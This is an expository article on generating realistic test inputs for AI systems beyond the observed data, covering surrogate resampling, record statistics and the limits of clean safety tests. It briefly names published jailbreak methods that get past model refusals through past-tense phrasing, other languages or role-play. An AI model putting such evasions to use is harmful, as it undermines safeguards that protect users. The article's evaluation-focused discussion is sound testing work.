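# Generating Realistic Test Inputs for AI Systems Beyond the Range of Observed Data

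## What a test input stands for and what a record covers

Before releasing an AI system, developers test it on *test inputs*, which stand in for the inputs it will receive in use. A test input might be a time series for a forecasting program, a photograph for an image classifier, a road scene for a driving system, or a conversation for a chatbot. People write some test inputs by hand, but they build many more from a *record*, which here means the past data available to whoever builds the test, such as ten years of sales figures, a month of dashcam video, or last spring's chat logs. A record is useful because it captures what really happened, but the system will be used after the record ends, on inputs that may resemble the record closely or hardly at all.

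### A record of six values

Suppose a shop's entire record of daily demand for a product is six days of counts: 3, 9, 4, 2, 8, 5.

The *marginal distribution* is how often each value occurs, ignoring order and context. Here each value occurs once, the mean is about 5.2, and demand reached 8 or more on a third of the days. Sorting the series into 2, 3, 4, 5, 8, 9 changes none of this, but it does change the *dependence*, which is how values are related to each other across time (or, in larger data sets, across places or variables). In the original order, a quieter day follows each of the two busy ones (9 then 4, 8 then 5), while in the sorted order demand rises every day. The usual measure of dependence across time is the lag-one autocorrelation, which is the sum of the products of each day's deviation from the mean and the next day's, divided by the sum of the squared deviations. It is −0.48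 for the original series and +0.51 for the sorted one. A program that reorders stock could do well on one series and badly on the other.

The marginal distribution and dependence make up the *statistical structure* of the record. Much of the skill in generating test inputs is in choosing which parts of this structure to keep. A *surrogate*, for example, is an artificial data set that keeps chosen statistics of the record and randomizes the rest.

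The *observed range* is the region of possible inputs that the record covers. For single days, it runs from 2 to 9 sales. For consecutive days, the record has only five pairs, and the highest two-day total is 13. Selling 9 units one day and 8 the next would exceed that total, even though neither daily figure is new. The more parts an input has, the smaller the share of possible inputs a record covers, so even a log of a million conversations contains almost none of the conversations people could have.

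Finally, a process is *stationary* if its statistics do not change over time. As long as the shop's customers keep their habits, last week's demand is weak evidence about next week's. If the competitor across the road closes, demand changes and the six values no longer describe it.

### Representative tests and stress tests

In a *representative test*, each kind of input appears as often as it will in use. If the system fails on 20 of 100,000 inputs in such a test, it should fail at that rate in use, give or take sampling error. A *stress test* consists of inputs that the builder chose for their difficulty, so its failure rate depends on how difficult the builder made it and is not the rate in use.

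A model's failure rate on a stress test can differ greatly from its failure rate in use, and the two can move in opposite directions. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes work at OpenAI that replayed past ChatGPT conversations to new models. It also compares misbehaviour rates in actual use with results on "challenging prompts", which are real user messages that had already made a model misbehave. For violent wrongdoing, GPT-5 failed on 1.8% of the challenging prompts and in 35.2 of every 100,000 replies in use, about a fiftyfold difference. One would expect a gap like that, but with the next model, GPT-5.1, the rate on the challenging prompts rose to 4.1% while the rate in use fell to 19.7 per 100,000. A forecast based on the stress test would therefore have been wrong about both the size of the rate in use and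 the direction in which it changed.

This was not unusual. Across nine categories of forbidden content and three successive releases, Williams and colleagues found 13 cases in which the rate in use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The hard prompts showed the right direction of change in 7 of them, although three of the six misses were ties, because no model produced extremist content on the hard prompts.

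A stress test checks whether a system can fail in a given way. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that one reproducible harmful output is strong evidence that it can, while a clean result is almost no evidence that it can't, however many prompts were tried. Representative tests are poorly suited to this because they seldom include rare failures. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a representative sample of one million has less than a 10% chance of containing it.

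### Three ways of lying beyond the record

The simplest case is a value larger than any in the record. Until June 2021, the highest temperature recorded in Canada was 45.0°C, set in Saskatchewan in July 1937. Environment and Climate Change Canada (2021) reported 46.6°C at Lytton, British Columbia, on 27 June and 47.9°C the next day. On 29 June, according to Axios' *Pacific Northwest heat wave, Canada temperature record shock experts* (2021), Lytton reached 121°F (over 49°C), more than 4°C above the 1937 record. For a chatbot, the equivalent would be a user pasting in a document several times longer than anything in the logs.

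An input can also combine familiar values in a new way, or put them in a new order, like the shop's 9 followed by an 8. A combination of rain and storm surge nearly flooded the north of the Netherlands in January 2012. The area drains into the sea by gravity at low tide. More than 60 mm of rain fell on it in five days, while storm surges held the sea so high that five tides in a row passed without drainage. *Analysis of a compounding surge and precipitation event in the Netherlands* (van den Hurk, van Meijgaard and colleagues, 2014) puts both the rain and the surge at roughly once-in-ten-years levels. Neither would have caused major problems on its own, according to *ICOWEX*, a project page of the Dutch weather institute KNMI.

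The measured record was too short to show how often heavy rain and storm surge coincide, so van den Hurk and colleagues used a regional climate model to simulate 800 years of weather. They then shuffled the data, pairing the rain from one run with the surge from another, which preserved the marginal distributions of rain and surge but removed the dependence between them. The inland water passed its warning level about once in 150 years in the shuffled weather and more than twice as often in the original simulation, because the same low-pressure systems bring both the rain and the wind. Test inputs that matched rain and surge perfectly, but separately, would therefore have underestimated how often the water passes that level by more than half.

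Chatbot logs can have a similar gap. Kaur lists published attacks that get past a model's refusals by putting a request into the past tense, another language or a role-play. Chat logs contain many role-plays, many languages and many requests that the model refuses, but they may well not contain a role-play in Portuguese that includes such a request.

The remaining possibility is that the process itself has changed. In *Record-breaking extremes in a warming climate*, Fischer, Bador and colleagues (2025) found about four times as many all-time daily heat records on land in 2016–2024 as a stationary climate would produce, and about half as many cold records. Chatbot use changes faster than climate. Williams and colleagues mention new applications, world events, newly connected outside tools and the seasons as sources of change. Once a chatbot can read a user's calendar, people send it requests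 they had no reason to send before, so a builder won't find them in the old logs.

An event may belong under more than one of these headings. The Lytton heat, for example, was a larger value and also came in a warming climate. One broken record does not show that the process has changed, because an unchanged process also produces new records, more often than many people expect.

### How often records fall when nothing changes

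Take *m* past values and *n* future ones, all independent draws from one continuous distribution. (Continuous, so that there are no ties.) Before anyone looks at the values, nothing distinguishes one draw from another, so the largest of all *m* + *n* is equally likely to be in any position. Of those positions, *n* lie in the future. Therefore

P(largest of the next *n* exceeds largest of the past *m*) = *n* / (*m* + *n*).

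The formula does not depend on the shape of the distribution. Wilks, in *Recurrence of Extreme Observations*, derived the same formula by a longer route. Let *F* be the chance that a new draw falls below the old maximum. *F* is unknown, but its probability density is *mF*^(*m*−1) whatever the distribution. Given *F*, all *n* new draws stay below the old maximum with probability *F*^*n*. Integrating the product of the density and this probability over *F* from 0 to 1 gives *m*/(*m* + *n*), the chance that no new draw exceeds the old maximum.

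Real weather can behave this way. Glick, in *Breaking Records and Breaking Boards*, took 65 years of monthly precipitation in Vancouver. If every rank is equally likely, the second year sets a new high with probability 1/2, the third with probability 1/3, and so on, so a series should contain 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/65 = 4.76 records on average. Glick counted highs and lows, forwards and backwards in time, for each of the twelve months, and got an average of 4.77. (The 48 counts reuse the same twelve series, so the agreement is somewhat less impressive than it looks.)

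If engineers test a flood wall against the worst of the past 50 years, the chance of a worse year in the next 10 is 10/60, or 1 in 6, even if the climate does not change. If low values matter as well as high ones, Wilks gives the chance of leaving the observed range at either end as 1 − *m*(*m* − 1)/[(*m* + *n*)(*m* + *n* − 1)], which is 31% for the same years. For the shop, the chance that demand goes above 9 on at least one of the next six days is one half if its days are independent, but the up-and-down pattern in the record gives some reason to doubt that they are.

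The comparison is much more lopsided for AI systems, because far more people use them than test them. With 1,000 tests and a million uses, the chance that the most extreme input in use exceeds the most extreme one in testing is 1,000,000/1,001,000, or 99.9%. "Extreme" can refer to any score on a continuous scale, such as length. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, uses a more informative score. A language model answers the same query differently on different tries, so the paper defines a query's *elicitation probability* as the probability that an answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Many queries that look harmless in a single try have a small but nonzero elicitation probability.

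Jones and colleagues deliberately assume that the queries in testing and in use come from the same distribution. Failures that testing missed still appear in use, only because the number of queries in use, *n*, is so much larger than the number tested, *m*. In one of their examples, a developer has seen 100 jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards) fail and wants to know about the next 10,000. The formula gives a 99% chance that at least one of the 10,000 has a higher elicitation probability than any of the first 100.

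It may be only slightly higher, since the formula doesn't give the margin, and a more extreme input need not make the system fail. The formula also depends on the values being independent and stationary. Fischer and colleagues note that if the values trend steadily upward, the chance that the next one sets a record is roughly the sum of one over the length of the series and a second term proportional to the trend divided by the year-to-year scatter. The first term shrinks as the series lengthens but the second hardly does, so past a certain point more years of data add very little protection.

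### What a clean test allows

The other calculation concerns failures instead of inputs. Suppose a system goes through *N* independent trials without failing. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of this would be (1 − *p*)^*N*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*N*, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. At 95% confidence, the result is compatible with any failure rate from zero to about 3/*N*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For example, a thousand trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 failures in a million uses.

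Kaur applies the rule to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. No failures in 520 trials is compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.57%, or about one in 174. A model that fails once in 1,000 trials on average has a 59% chance of passing all 520, and it takes about 3,000 trials to bring that chance down to 5%.

These figures treat the prompts as independent, which they rarely are. Benchmarks tend to consist of variations on a few templates, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the others. The standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*, where *k* is the size of a family of related prompts and *ρ* is the correlation within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 520 prompts then count as about 150, and the upper bound rises from 0.57% to around 2%. Kaur describes putting the reduced count into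 such formulas as a rough approximation, but related prompts certainly make a clean result weaker evidence.

The bound also applies only to inputs like those in the test. If inputs that cause failures are rare in the test but common in use, the failure rate in use can be almost anything. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries, using software that scores how close two texts are in meaning. Similarity averaged 0.19 among the benchmark prompts and 0.055 between benchmark prompts and real queries. This gap is hardly a fault in a stress test, and because the real queries came from ordinary users, the comparison doesn't establish how close the benchmarks are to what attackers send. But to apply the 3/*N* bound to public use, a developer has to assume that ordinary inputs are no more likely to cause a failure than the test inputs. That is often plausible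 when experts picked the test prompts for their difficulty. If the test inputs were built from a record of past use, the developer is assuming that use has not changed in any way that matters, which nobody can check from the record alone.

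## Surrogate resampling: new series with the statistics of the old

A record contains one history, and a test usually needs many. The shop from the last section has six days of sales, but a program that reorders its stock should also handle other, equally plausible weeks. The crudest way to produce such weeks is to shuffle the six values, which keeps the marginal distribution but loses the dependence between days. The methods in this section try to keep more of that dependence.

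### A control experiment for chaos

Physicists developed most of these methods for another purpose. Some were looking for chaos (erratic behaviour produced by a simple deterministic rule) in records such as brain waves and sunspot counts. They estimated the "dimension" of a series, roughly the number of variables driving it, and took a low estimate as a sign of chaos. But short, noisy series with ordinary autocorrelation can also give low estimates.

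Theiler, Eubank and colleagues (1992), in *Testing for nonlinearity in time series*, proposed a control experiment. The analyst generates many surrogates that keep the record's mean, variance and autocorrelation, then computes the same statistic for the record and each surrogate. The surrogates represent the hypothesis that the process is *linear*, meaning that each value is a weighted sum of earlier values plus normally distributed random noise. If the record's statistic differs markedly from the surrogates', the analyst rejects this hypothesis.

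Theiler and colleagues tried this on a chaotic equation, which they first sampled so often that neighbouring values were almost identical. The estimated dimension settled at a low figure, which a naive reader would have taken as evidence of chaos. But the estimates for the surrogates also settled at a low figure, so the autocorrelation alone could explain it. With samples 30 times further apart, the estimates for the record and the surrogates differed clearly. This difference is hard to see without a statistic. When they printed a chaotic series among seven of its surrogates, they remarked that the real one is often not obvious by eye.

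The test needs few surrogates. If the hypothesis is true, the record is just one more draw, so with 19 surrogates the chance that the record has the lowest value of the statistic is 1/20. (The same argument about ranks gave the formula for broken records.) In their review *Surrogate time series*, Schreiber and Schmitz prefer this rank test to counting standard deviations, because many of these statistics do not follow a normal distribution.

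Physicists compare a record with its surrogates to discover structure that the surrogates lack. When a developer uses surrogates as test inputs, that missing structure is a gap in the test, because the system will meet it in use. The same comparison can help the developer judge the surrogates. If the record differs significantly from them on a statistic that matters to the system, they are poor inputs, though how poor depends on the size of the difference. Prichard and Theiler (1994), in *Generating surrogate data for time series with several simultaneously measured variables*, found that a recording of brain waves differed significantly from its surrogates, but from some of them by only a few per cent.

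If the record does not stand out from its surrogates, we can conclude less. Schreiber and Schmitz compared 1,560 monthly values of the Southern Oscillation Index, a measure of Pacific climate, with 99 surrogates and found the record no easier to predict than the surrogates. They thought that the climate process was most likely still nonlinear and that one monthly series captures too little of it to show this.

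Water engineers were among those who adapted surrogate series, used as controls in hypothesis tests, for simulation. They need many plausible histories of river flow to choose the size of a reservoir, but they have only one actual history. Brunner, Bárdossy and Furrer (2019), in *Stochastic simulation of streamflow time series using phase randomization*, noted that hydrologists had rarely used phase randomization, the physicists' main algorithm, for anything but hypothesis tests, and built a generator of daily flows around it.

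### Phase randomization step by step

That algorithm is *phase randomization*. It relies on the fact that any series of equally spaced values is the sum of its mean and a set of regular waves. Each wave has an amplitude, which is its height, and a phase, which is an angle that fixes where its peaks fall. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Take the Fourier transform of the record, which gives the amplitude and phase of every wave.
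2. Keep the amplitudes.
3. Replace each phase with an angle drawn at random between 0° and 360°.
4. Invert the transform, which means adding the waves up again.

The shop's record (3, 9, 4, 2, 8, 5) is the sum of its mean, 5.17, and three waves. The wave that repeats every six days has an amplitude of 0.67, the three-day wave 3.53 and the two-day wave 0.17. The three-day wave is by far the largest because the two busy days are three days apart.

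A real surrogate would use random phases. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose we draw a phase of zero for both larger waves, so they peak on day 1. The two-day wave alternates between up and down, so its sign can only stay the same or flip, and here it stays the same.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Day 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record | 3 | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Mean | 5.17 | 5.17 | 5.17 | 5.17 | 5.17 | 5.17 |
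| Six-day wave | 0.67 | 0.33 | −0.33 | −0.67 | −0.33 | 0.33 |
| Three-day wave | 3.53 | −1.76 | −1.76 | 3.53 | −1.76 | −1.76 |
| Two-day wave | −0.17 | 0.17 | −0.17 | 0.17 | −0.17 | 0.17 |
| Surrogate | 9.19 | 3.90 | 2.90 | 8.19 | 2.90 | 3.90 |

(The last row adds the unrounded figures.) The surrogate still has two busy days three days apart, but they now fall on days 1 and 4.

To see why the autocorrelation survives, multiply the series, minus its mean, by a copy of itself shifted by *τ* days, and average over all days. The product of two different waves averages to zero over a full cycle. A wave times its own shifted copy averages to half its squared amplitude times the cosine of the shift. (The two-day wave is an exception and contributes its full squared amplitude.) For the six days this gives

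*C*(*τ*) = ½ · 0.67² · cos(60°*τ*) + ½ · 3.53² · cos(120°*τ*) + 0.17² · cos(180°*τ*).

The phases do not appear in this sum, so changing them cannot change *C*. For a shift of one day, the three terms are 0.11, −3.11 and −0.03, which add up to −3.03. Dividing by the variance, 6.47, gives an autocorrelation of −0.47 for both the record and the surrogate. The Wiener–Khinchin theorem is the general form of this result.

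The last section gave the record's lag-one autocorrelation as −0.48. The value differs slightly here because the Fourier transform treats the series as a loop in which day 1 follows day 6. Theiler, Linsay and Rubin (1993), in *Detecting Nonlinearity in Data with Long Coherence Times*, point out that phase randomization exactly preserves only this circular autocorrelation. The ordinary autocorrelation changes from −0.48 in the record to −0.34 in the surrogate. The extra pair, day 6 and day 1, matters a great deal in a six-day series but usually makes little difference in one with thousands of days.

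If the record ends far from where it began, joining its ends into a loop creates a sudden jump, and randomizing the phases spreads that jump over the whole surrogate as a fine jitter. In Schreiber and Schmitz's example, a smooth series of 1,500 values, the jump accounted for only 0.45% of the total variation, but the surrogate was visibly "crinkly". To avoid this, they used a stretch of 1,350 values whose ends matched almost perfectly.

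Strong regular cycles, such as a weekly pattern in sales, cause a different problem. Theiler, Eubank and colleagues noted that the transform spreads such a cycle over neighbouring frequencies, which drift in and out of step once their phases are randomised. Brunner and colleagues therefore remove the seasonal cycle from the river flows first and restore it at the end.

### Putting the original values back

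The surrogate above contains a value of 9.19 sales, but real sales counts are whole numbers. More seriously, a sum of many waves with random phases tends towards a normal distribution. If a record consists mostly of quiet days with a few huge ones, its phase-randomized surrogates will have milder peaks and may have days with negative sales.

The usual repair replaces the smallest value in the surrogate with the smallest value in the record, the second smallest with the second smallest, and so on. In the example, days 3 and 5 tie at 2.90 and days 2 and 6 tie at 3.90 because the phases are zero. If the earlier day in each tie gets the lower value, the result is 9, 4, 2, 8, 3, 5. The marginal distribution now matches the record's exactly, but the circular autocorrelation has changed from −0.47 to −0.42.

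Theiler, Eubank and colleagues add a step before phase randomization. Their *amplitude-adjusted* algorithm assumes that the record is a normally distributed linear series whose values have been changed by a fixed distortion that preserves their ranks. It draws as many normal random numbers as the record has values and arranges them in the rank order of the record. It then randomizes the phases of this new series and rearranges the record's original values to match the rank order of the result.

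With a finite record, the algorithm can only estimate the distortion. The errors in the estimate are nearly unrelated from one value to the next, so they act like added noise and weaken the autocorrelation. This caused frequent false alarms in an experiment by Schreiber and Schmitz (1996), reported in *Improved surrogate data for nonlinearity tests*. They generated series of 2,048 values from a linear process with a mild distortion and tested each for nonlinearity against 19 amplitude-adjusted surrogates. The false alarm rate should have been 5%, but it was 66% over 300 trials.

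Their alternative starts from a random shuffle of the record and alternates two corrections. The first takes the Fourier transform, replaces the amplitudes with those of the record, keeps the current phases and transforms back. This changes the values in the series, so the second replaces them with the record's values, matched by rank. That slightly alters the amplitudes, so the two steps repeat. In the same experiment, about seven rounds reduced the false alarm rate to the expected 5%.

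The procedure stops when correcting the amplitudes no longer changes any ranks. With six values, this can happen immediately. The series 9, 4, 2, 8, 3, 5 has wave amplitudes of 1.15, 3.33 and 0.50, while the record's are 0.67, 3.53 and 0.17. Correcting them gives 9.11, 3.57, 2.66, 8.28, 3.24, 4.15, and restoring the values by rank gives 9, 4, 2, 8, 3, 5 again. In general, only trivial rearrangements, such as starting the loop on a different day, match both the values and the amplitudes exactly. The remaining error shrinks with longer records, and in one of Schreiber and Schmitz's examples it fell in inverse proportion to the square root of the length.

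The surrogates from either method are also less random than they appear. Räth and Monetti (2008), in *Surrogates with random Fourier Phases*, observed that both algorithms impose random phases only before the first inverse transform, and that nobody had checked how the later steps affect them. For a standard chaotic system, they found surrogates whose phases had become correlated again. *Surrogate-assisted network analysis of nonlinear time series* (2016) reports that plain phase randomization does not have this problem. These correlations can hide real nonlinearity in a hypothesis test. They matter less in test inputs, although they still add structure that nobody chose to include.

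### Several series at once

Many AI systems receive several series together, such as sales and temperature, or readings from a dozen sensors. If a builder randomizes each series separately, each keeps its own autocorrelation but loses its connection with the others, as happened to rain and storm surge in the shuffled Dutch weather.

Prichard and Theiler found a simple way round this. The correlations between two series, at every time lag, depend on the amplitudes of their waves and the difference between their phases at each frequency. So the builder draws a random angle for each frequency and adds it to the phases of both series. If a wave in temperature runs a day ahead of the matching wave in ice cream sales, both shift by the same amount and temperature still leads by a day. The angles must be added to the old phases, because giving both series the same new phases would make matching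 waves peak together and erase the lead.

Common phases preserve the correlation between series, but correlation is an average over the whole record. Suppose rain and surge were unrelated on ordinary days and rose together only in the worst storms. The surrogates would reproduce the overall correlation but spread it across all weather, so the heaviest rain and the highest surge would coincide too rarely.

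Brunner and colleagues used common phases to simulate four Swiss rivers together, from 50 years of daily flows. The generator reproduced the distribution of flows and the temporal correlation well, but sometimes underestimated the correlation between rivers. Common phases preserve that correlation only until the last step, which converts the values back to realistic flows separately for each river. That step uses a fitted curve instead of the observed values, which lets the generator exceed the observed range, as the next section explains. The software has since gained a weather generator for many sites and a version for flows whose statistics change over time, according to the package description, *Stochastic Simulation of Streamflow Time Series using Phase Randomization* (Brunner and Furrer, 2024).

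### Resampling blocks and neighbours

Waves are unnecessary if the builder copies pieces of the record itself. The ordinary *bootstrap* draws single values at random and puts each one back before the next draw, so it loses the dependence just as shuffling does. The *block bootstrap*, which Theiler, Linsay and Rubin trace to the statisticians Künsch and Politis and Romano, draws stretches of consecutive values instead. Its circular version works like this:

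1. Join the end of the record to its beginning.
2. Choose a block length *L*.
3. Pick a random starting day and copy *L* consecutive values.
4. Repeat, placing the blocks end to end, until the new series is long enough, and cut off any excess.

With *L* = 2 and starting days 2, 5 and 6, the shop's record yields 9, 4, then 8, 5, then 5, 3. The value 5 appears twice and 2 is missing, so the marginal distribution matches only on average over many series. Each block keeps consecutive days from the record together, but the joins put unrelated days side by side. At one join in 36, on average, a block ending in 9 comes before one starting with 8, which produces the pair of busy days that the record lacks. This rate comes from choosing blocks at random and doesn't estimate how often such a pair would occur in the shop.

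The block length *L* controls how much dependence the new series keeps. One in every *L* neighbouring pairs spans a join between blocks, which on average multiplies the lag-one autocovariance by 1 − 1/*L*. For the shop with *L* = 2, the autocorrelation weakens from −0.47 to about −0.23. Longer blocks preserve more dependence but give less variety, and a single block as long as the record reproduces the record with a different starting day. For chat logs the natural block is a whole conversation, since joining halves of different conversations would rarely make sense.

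*Nearest-neighbour resampling* avoids arbitrary joins by choosing each new value based on the current one. It finds the *k* values in the record most similar to the current value, picks one at random, and appends the value that followed it. Suppose *k* = 2 and the current value is 5. The closest values that have a successor are 4, which was followed by 2, and 3, which was followed by 9, so the next value is 2 or 9. If it is 9, the closest values are 9 and 8, and the next is 4 or 5. One possible series is 5, 9, 5, 2, 8, 4. Because the method copies what followed similar values, it can reproduce patterns that no weighted sum could express, such as demand that collapses only after it passes some threshold.

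This method can never produce 3, because 3 is the first value in the shop's record and never follows another. It also uses no information beyond the values it compares. A builder can match the last five days instead of one, but good matches then become scarce. Brunner and colleagues say that these resampling methods, as a group, have difficulty with dependence over long periods and can make the variance too large or too small.

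### What each method keeps

| Method | Marginal distribution | Autocorrelation | Nonlinear dependence | Asymmetry in time | Trends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling | Exact | Destroyed | Destroyed | Destroyed | Destroyed |
| Phase randomization | Mean and variance only | Exact, in its circular form | Destroyed | Destroyed | Turned into slow waves at random places |
| Amplitude-adjusted | Exact | Somewhat weakened | Mostly destroyed | Destroyed | As for phase randomization |
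| Iterative | Exact | Nearly exact | Mostly destroyed, with some accidental traces | Destroyed, or nearly so | As for phase randomization |
| Block bootstrap | Correct on average | Kept within blocks | Kept within blocks | Kept within blocks | Kept within blocks, broken at joins |
| Nearest-neighbour | Approximate | Kept over short periods | Kept over short periods | Kept over short periods | Mostly lost |

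Phase randomization does not preserve asymmetry in time, which is easy to overlook. A river rises within hours of a storm and takes days to fall, but the autocorrelation doesn't capture this difference because it is the same in both directions. A simple measure of the asymmetry is the sum of the cubed changes from each day to the next, which is positive when rises are steeper than falls. Around the shop's six-day loop, the sum is 264 for the record and exactly 0 for the phase-randomized surrogate. Other random phases give positive or negative sums that average out to zero. If a developer tested a flood-warning program on phase-randomized rivers, the water would on average rise as gently as it falls, giving the program more time to react than it will have in use.

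Most of these methods assume a stationary process, so they handle trends poorly. If sales doubled over the record, phase randomization treats the growth as part of a slow wave and can put its peak anywhere in the new series. The builder can remove the trend, randomize what is left and then add a trend back. *Temperature fluctuations in a changing climate* (2017) adds a smooth warming curve to each of 90 surrogate temperature series generated from a period before the warming began.

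Other methods leave the trend in place. *Band-phase-randomized Surrogates to assess nonlinearity in non-stationary time series* (2011) lists two. One makes surrogates separately for roughly stationary stretches and joins them, and the other shuffles values only over short distances. A third method randomizes the faster waves and leaves the slow ones unchanged. *A new surrogate data method for nonstationary time series* (2010) does this and also restores the original values by rank.

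Schreiber's *Constrained randomization of time series data* describes the most flexible approach. The builder specifies every statistic the surrogate should match, including nonlinear ones, and scores how far a shuffled series is from matching them. A search then swaps pairs of values to lower the score, occasionally accepting a worse score to avoid getting stuck. The method is slow and keeps only the properties the builder specified. With any of these methods, the builder still has to decide whether the old trend will continue.

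### Typical and constrained surrogates

A builder can also fit a model to the record and run it. The simplest model with any dependence makes each day's value a constant plus a multiple of the day before plus normal noise. Theiler, Eubank and colleagues give formulas that fit it from the mean, variance and lag-one autocorrelation. For the shop, they give

tomorrow = 7.63 − 0.48 × today + noise with a standard deviation of 2.24.

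After a day with 9 sales, the model predicts 3.3, and after a day with 2, it predicts 6.7. It also produces fractional sales, and negative sales on about 2% of days.

Surrogates generated from a fitted model are *typical*, while those that exactly preserve chosen properties of the record are *constrained*. *Constrained surrogates for arbitrary families of continuous probability distributions* (Moore and Altmann, September 2026) defines the distinction precisely. To make a typical surrogate, the analyst estimates a model's parameters and generates data as if the estimates were true. The ordinary bootstrap also produces typical surrogates, since it treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities.

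A constrained surrogate is drawn at random, with equal chances, from a set of series that meets three conditions. Every series in the set is equally probable under the hypothesis, the set contains the record, and starting from any other member would have produced the same set. Shuffling meets these conditions if the hypothesis is that the days are independent. The set then consists of the 720 orders of the six values, all equally probable. There are no parameters to estimate, so estimation error cannot distort the results.

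Moore and Altmann also point out that shuffling can't help estimate the probability of an event that has not yet occurred, because it only reorders the observed values and so preserves their minimum and maximum. Their own method preserves only the total of the six values, 31, if the builder assumes that sales follow an exponential distribution with an unknown rate. The algorithm picks two days, say those with 9 and 8 sales, replaces their values with two random numbers that have the same total, perhaps 14.2 and 2.8, and repeats this many times. This produces new values, but they depend on the assumed exponential shape, and the method treats the days as independent.

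The case for constrained surrogates is strong in hypothesis tests. Schreiber and Schmitz add that a fitted model never recovers the true process, and that the record is a very likely outcome of the model fitted to it, which makes the test less likely to reject that model. The choice is less clear for test inputs. Every shuffled or phase-randomized version of the shop's record has total sales of exactly 31, because these methods preserve the mean. A stock program could pass 10,000 such weeks without being tested on a week with 40 sales, which six days of data are far too few to rule out. The fitted model and the block bootstrap both allow weekly totals to vary. The problem is smaller with several years of data, since the builder can cut many weeks with different totals out of one long surrogate. But the whole surrogate still has the same average as those particular years, including whatever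 was accidental about it.

### Two uses in training AI systems

Researchers have used both kinds of surrogate to train AI systems, but not to test them. In training, a flawed surrogate makes the system somewhat worse, and a test on real data can reveal this. If the surrogates are themselves the test, any flaw in them directly distorts the result.

Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from the past*, trained classifiers to warn of critical transitions, which are sudden shifts of a system into a different state. Their records included sediment cores showing when the Mediterranean lost its oxygen, an Antarctic ice core covering the ends of several ice ages, tree-felling dates from Pueblo societies in the American Southwest, and beating clusters of chick heart cells. Such transitions are rare, so there are far too few examples to train a classifier. Ma and colleagues therefore split each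 stretch between two past transitions in the middle, labelled the earlier half "neutral" and the later half "pre-transition", and made thousands of surrogates of each. They trained the classifiers to tell the two apart, then applied them to real data leading up to later transitions.

In the sediment, ice and tree-felling records, the probability that the classifier assigned to "pre-transition" rose before all 12 of the later transitions. Two standard warning signs rose less often, variance before nine and lag-one autocorrelation before seven. A warning system must also avoid false alarms, so Ma and colleagues compared true and false alarms on six data sets. The classifier beat both standard signs on four. It tied with autocorrelation on the chick hearts and did worse than autocorrelation on one of the three sediment cores. The classifiers also scored 0.99 or 1.0 out of 1 on validation data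 held back from training, but this is much weaker evidence because the training data were surrogates of the same few stretches of history.

Ma and colleagues tried five kinds of surrogate, from plain shuffling to the iterative method, and report that all five worked, which they take as a sign of robustness. But shuffled surrogates contain no information about order, so a classifier trained on them can only have used the values themselves, for instance how widely they are spread. If that is enough, the success of the more elaborate surrogates is weak evidence that they reproduced the dependence faithfully. Ma and colleagues also state that the approach assumes the next transition will develop like earlier ones.

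Karzanov, Gulcehre and colleagues (2025), in *Regret-Optimized Portfolio Enhancement through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Future Looking Rewards*, trained an agent to move money between shares, government bonds and a standard mix of 60% shares and 40% bonds. An agent that learns by trial and error needs many rounds of practice, and with only one price history it can memorize which days were good. They therefore alternated the real history with versions resampled by a circular block bootstrap. They first considered a method that models the links between assets with a normal distribution, but dropped it because it poorly represented the tails, where crises fall.

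The average of 20 agents beat the 60/40 mix in all three test periods:

| Test period | Annual return, agent | Annual return, 60/40 | Largest fall from a peak, agent | Largest fall from a peak, 60/40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pandemic | 6.4% | 5.6% | 10.8% | 12.2% |
| Pandemic | 12.8% | 10.5% | 26.6% | 21.6% |
| After the pandemic | −0.7% | −2.6% | 20.5% | 22.5% |

In the pandemic period the agent earned more, but its value also fell further. On the data that Karzanov and colleagues used to choose between agents, it earned 6.9%, less than the 60/40 mix's 7.6%.

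It is hard to say how much of this is due to the bootstrap. Agents with the full set-up did worse than some others in training but better on new data, as would be expected if the resampled prices prevented memorizing. However, the set-up also raised transaction costs gradually during training, and combining resampling with rising costs worked better than using either alone.

The blocks were also very long. Karzanov and colleagues got the best results with blocks of 70–90% of the training history, so two blocks were enough to fill a new history. Each artificial history was therefore mostly the real one with a different starting date, one extra join and a repeated stretch. A crash in the training data might appear twice or not at all, but the agent never practised on a day worse than the worst in the record.

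## Values larger than any observed

As with the portfolio agent's training data, a series made only of recorded values can never exceed the highest value in the record. This limit applies to shuffling, the amplitude-adjusted and iterative surrogates, the block bootstrap and nearest-neighbour resampling. If a builder uses these methods to make 10,000 new weeks for the shop, no day in them will have 10 sales, because no day in the record did.

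If the shop's days are independent, the formula for broken records gives a 94% chance that its real sales will exceed 9 on at least one of the next 100 days. Some resampled series have an even lower maximum than the original record. When the ordinary bootstrap resamples a long record to make a series of the same length, there is a 37% chance that the record's highest value never appears.

### Totals can exceed the record

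The ceiling applies only to single values, and sums over several days can exceed any in the record. Cutting the shop's record into the blocks (3, 9), (4, 2) and (8, 5) and swapping the last two gives the series 3, 9, 8, 5, 4, 2. Its highest two-day total is 17, compared with 13 in the record. If blocks can repeat and start on any day, (3, 9) can come before (9, 4), which gives a two-day total of 18, and three blocks can add up to 39 sales in six days, compared with 31 in the record.

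These new extremes are hard to trust because they arise where two blocks join, and the method breaks the dependence there. If customers stock up on a busy day and stay home the next, the developer may be testing for a sequence, such as 9 sales followed by 8, that almost never happens. If busy days instead come in runs, as storms do, joining blocks at random produces too few runs.

Nearest-neighbour resampling can exceed the two-day record, but more conservatively. After a 9, it may copy the 5 that followed the 8, for a two-day total of 14. This is easier to defend because days of 8 and 9 are similar, but no single day can exceed 9.

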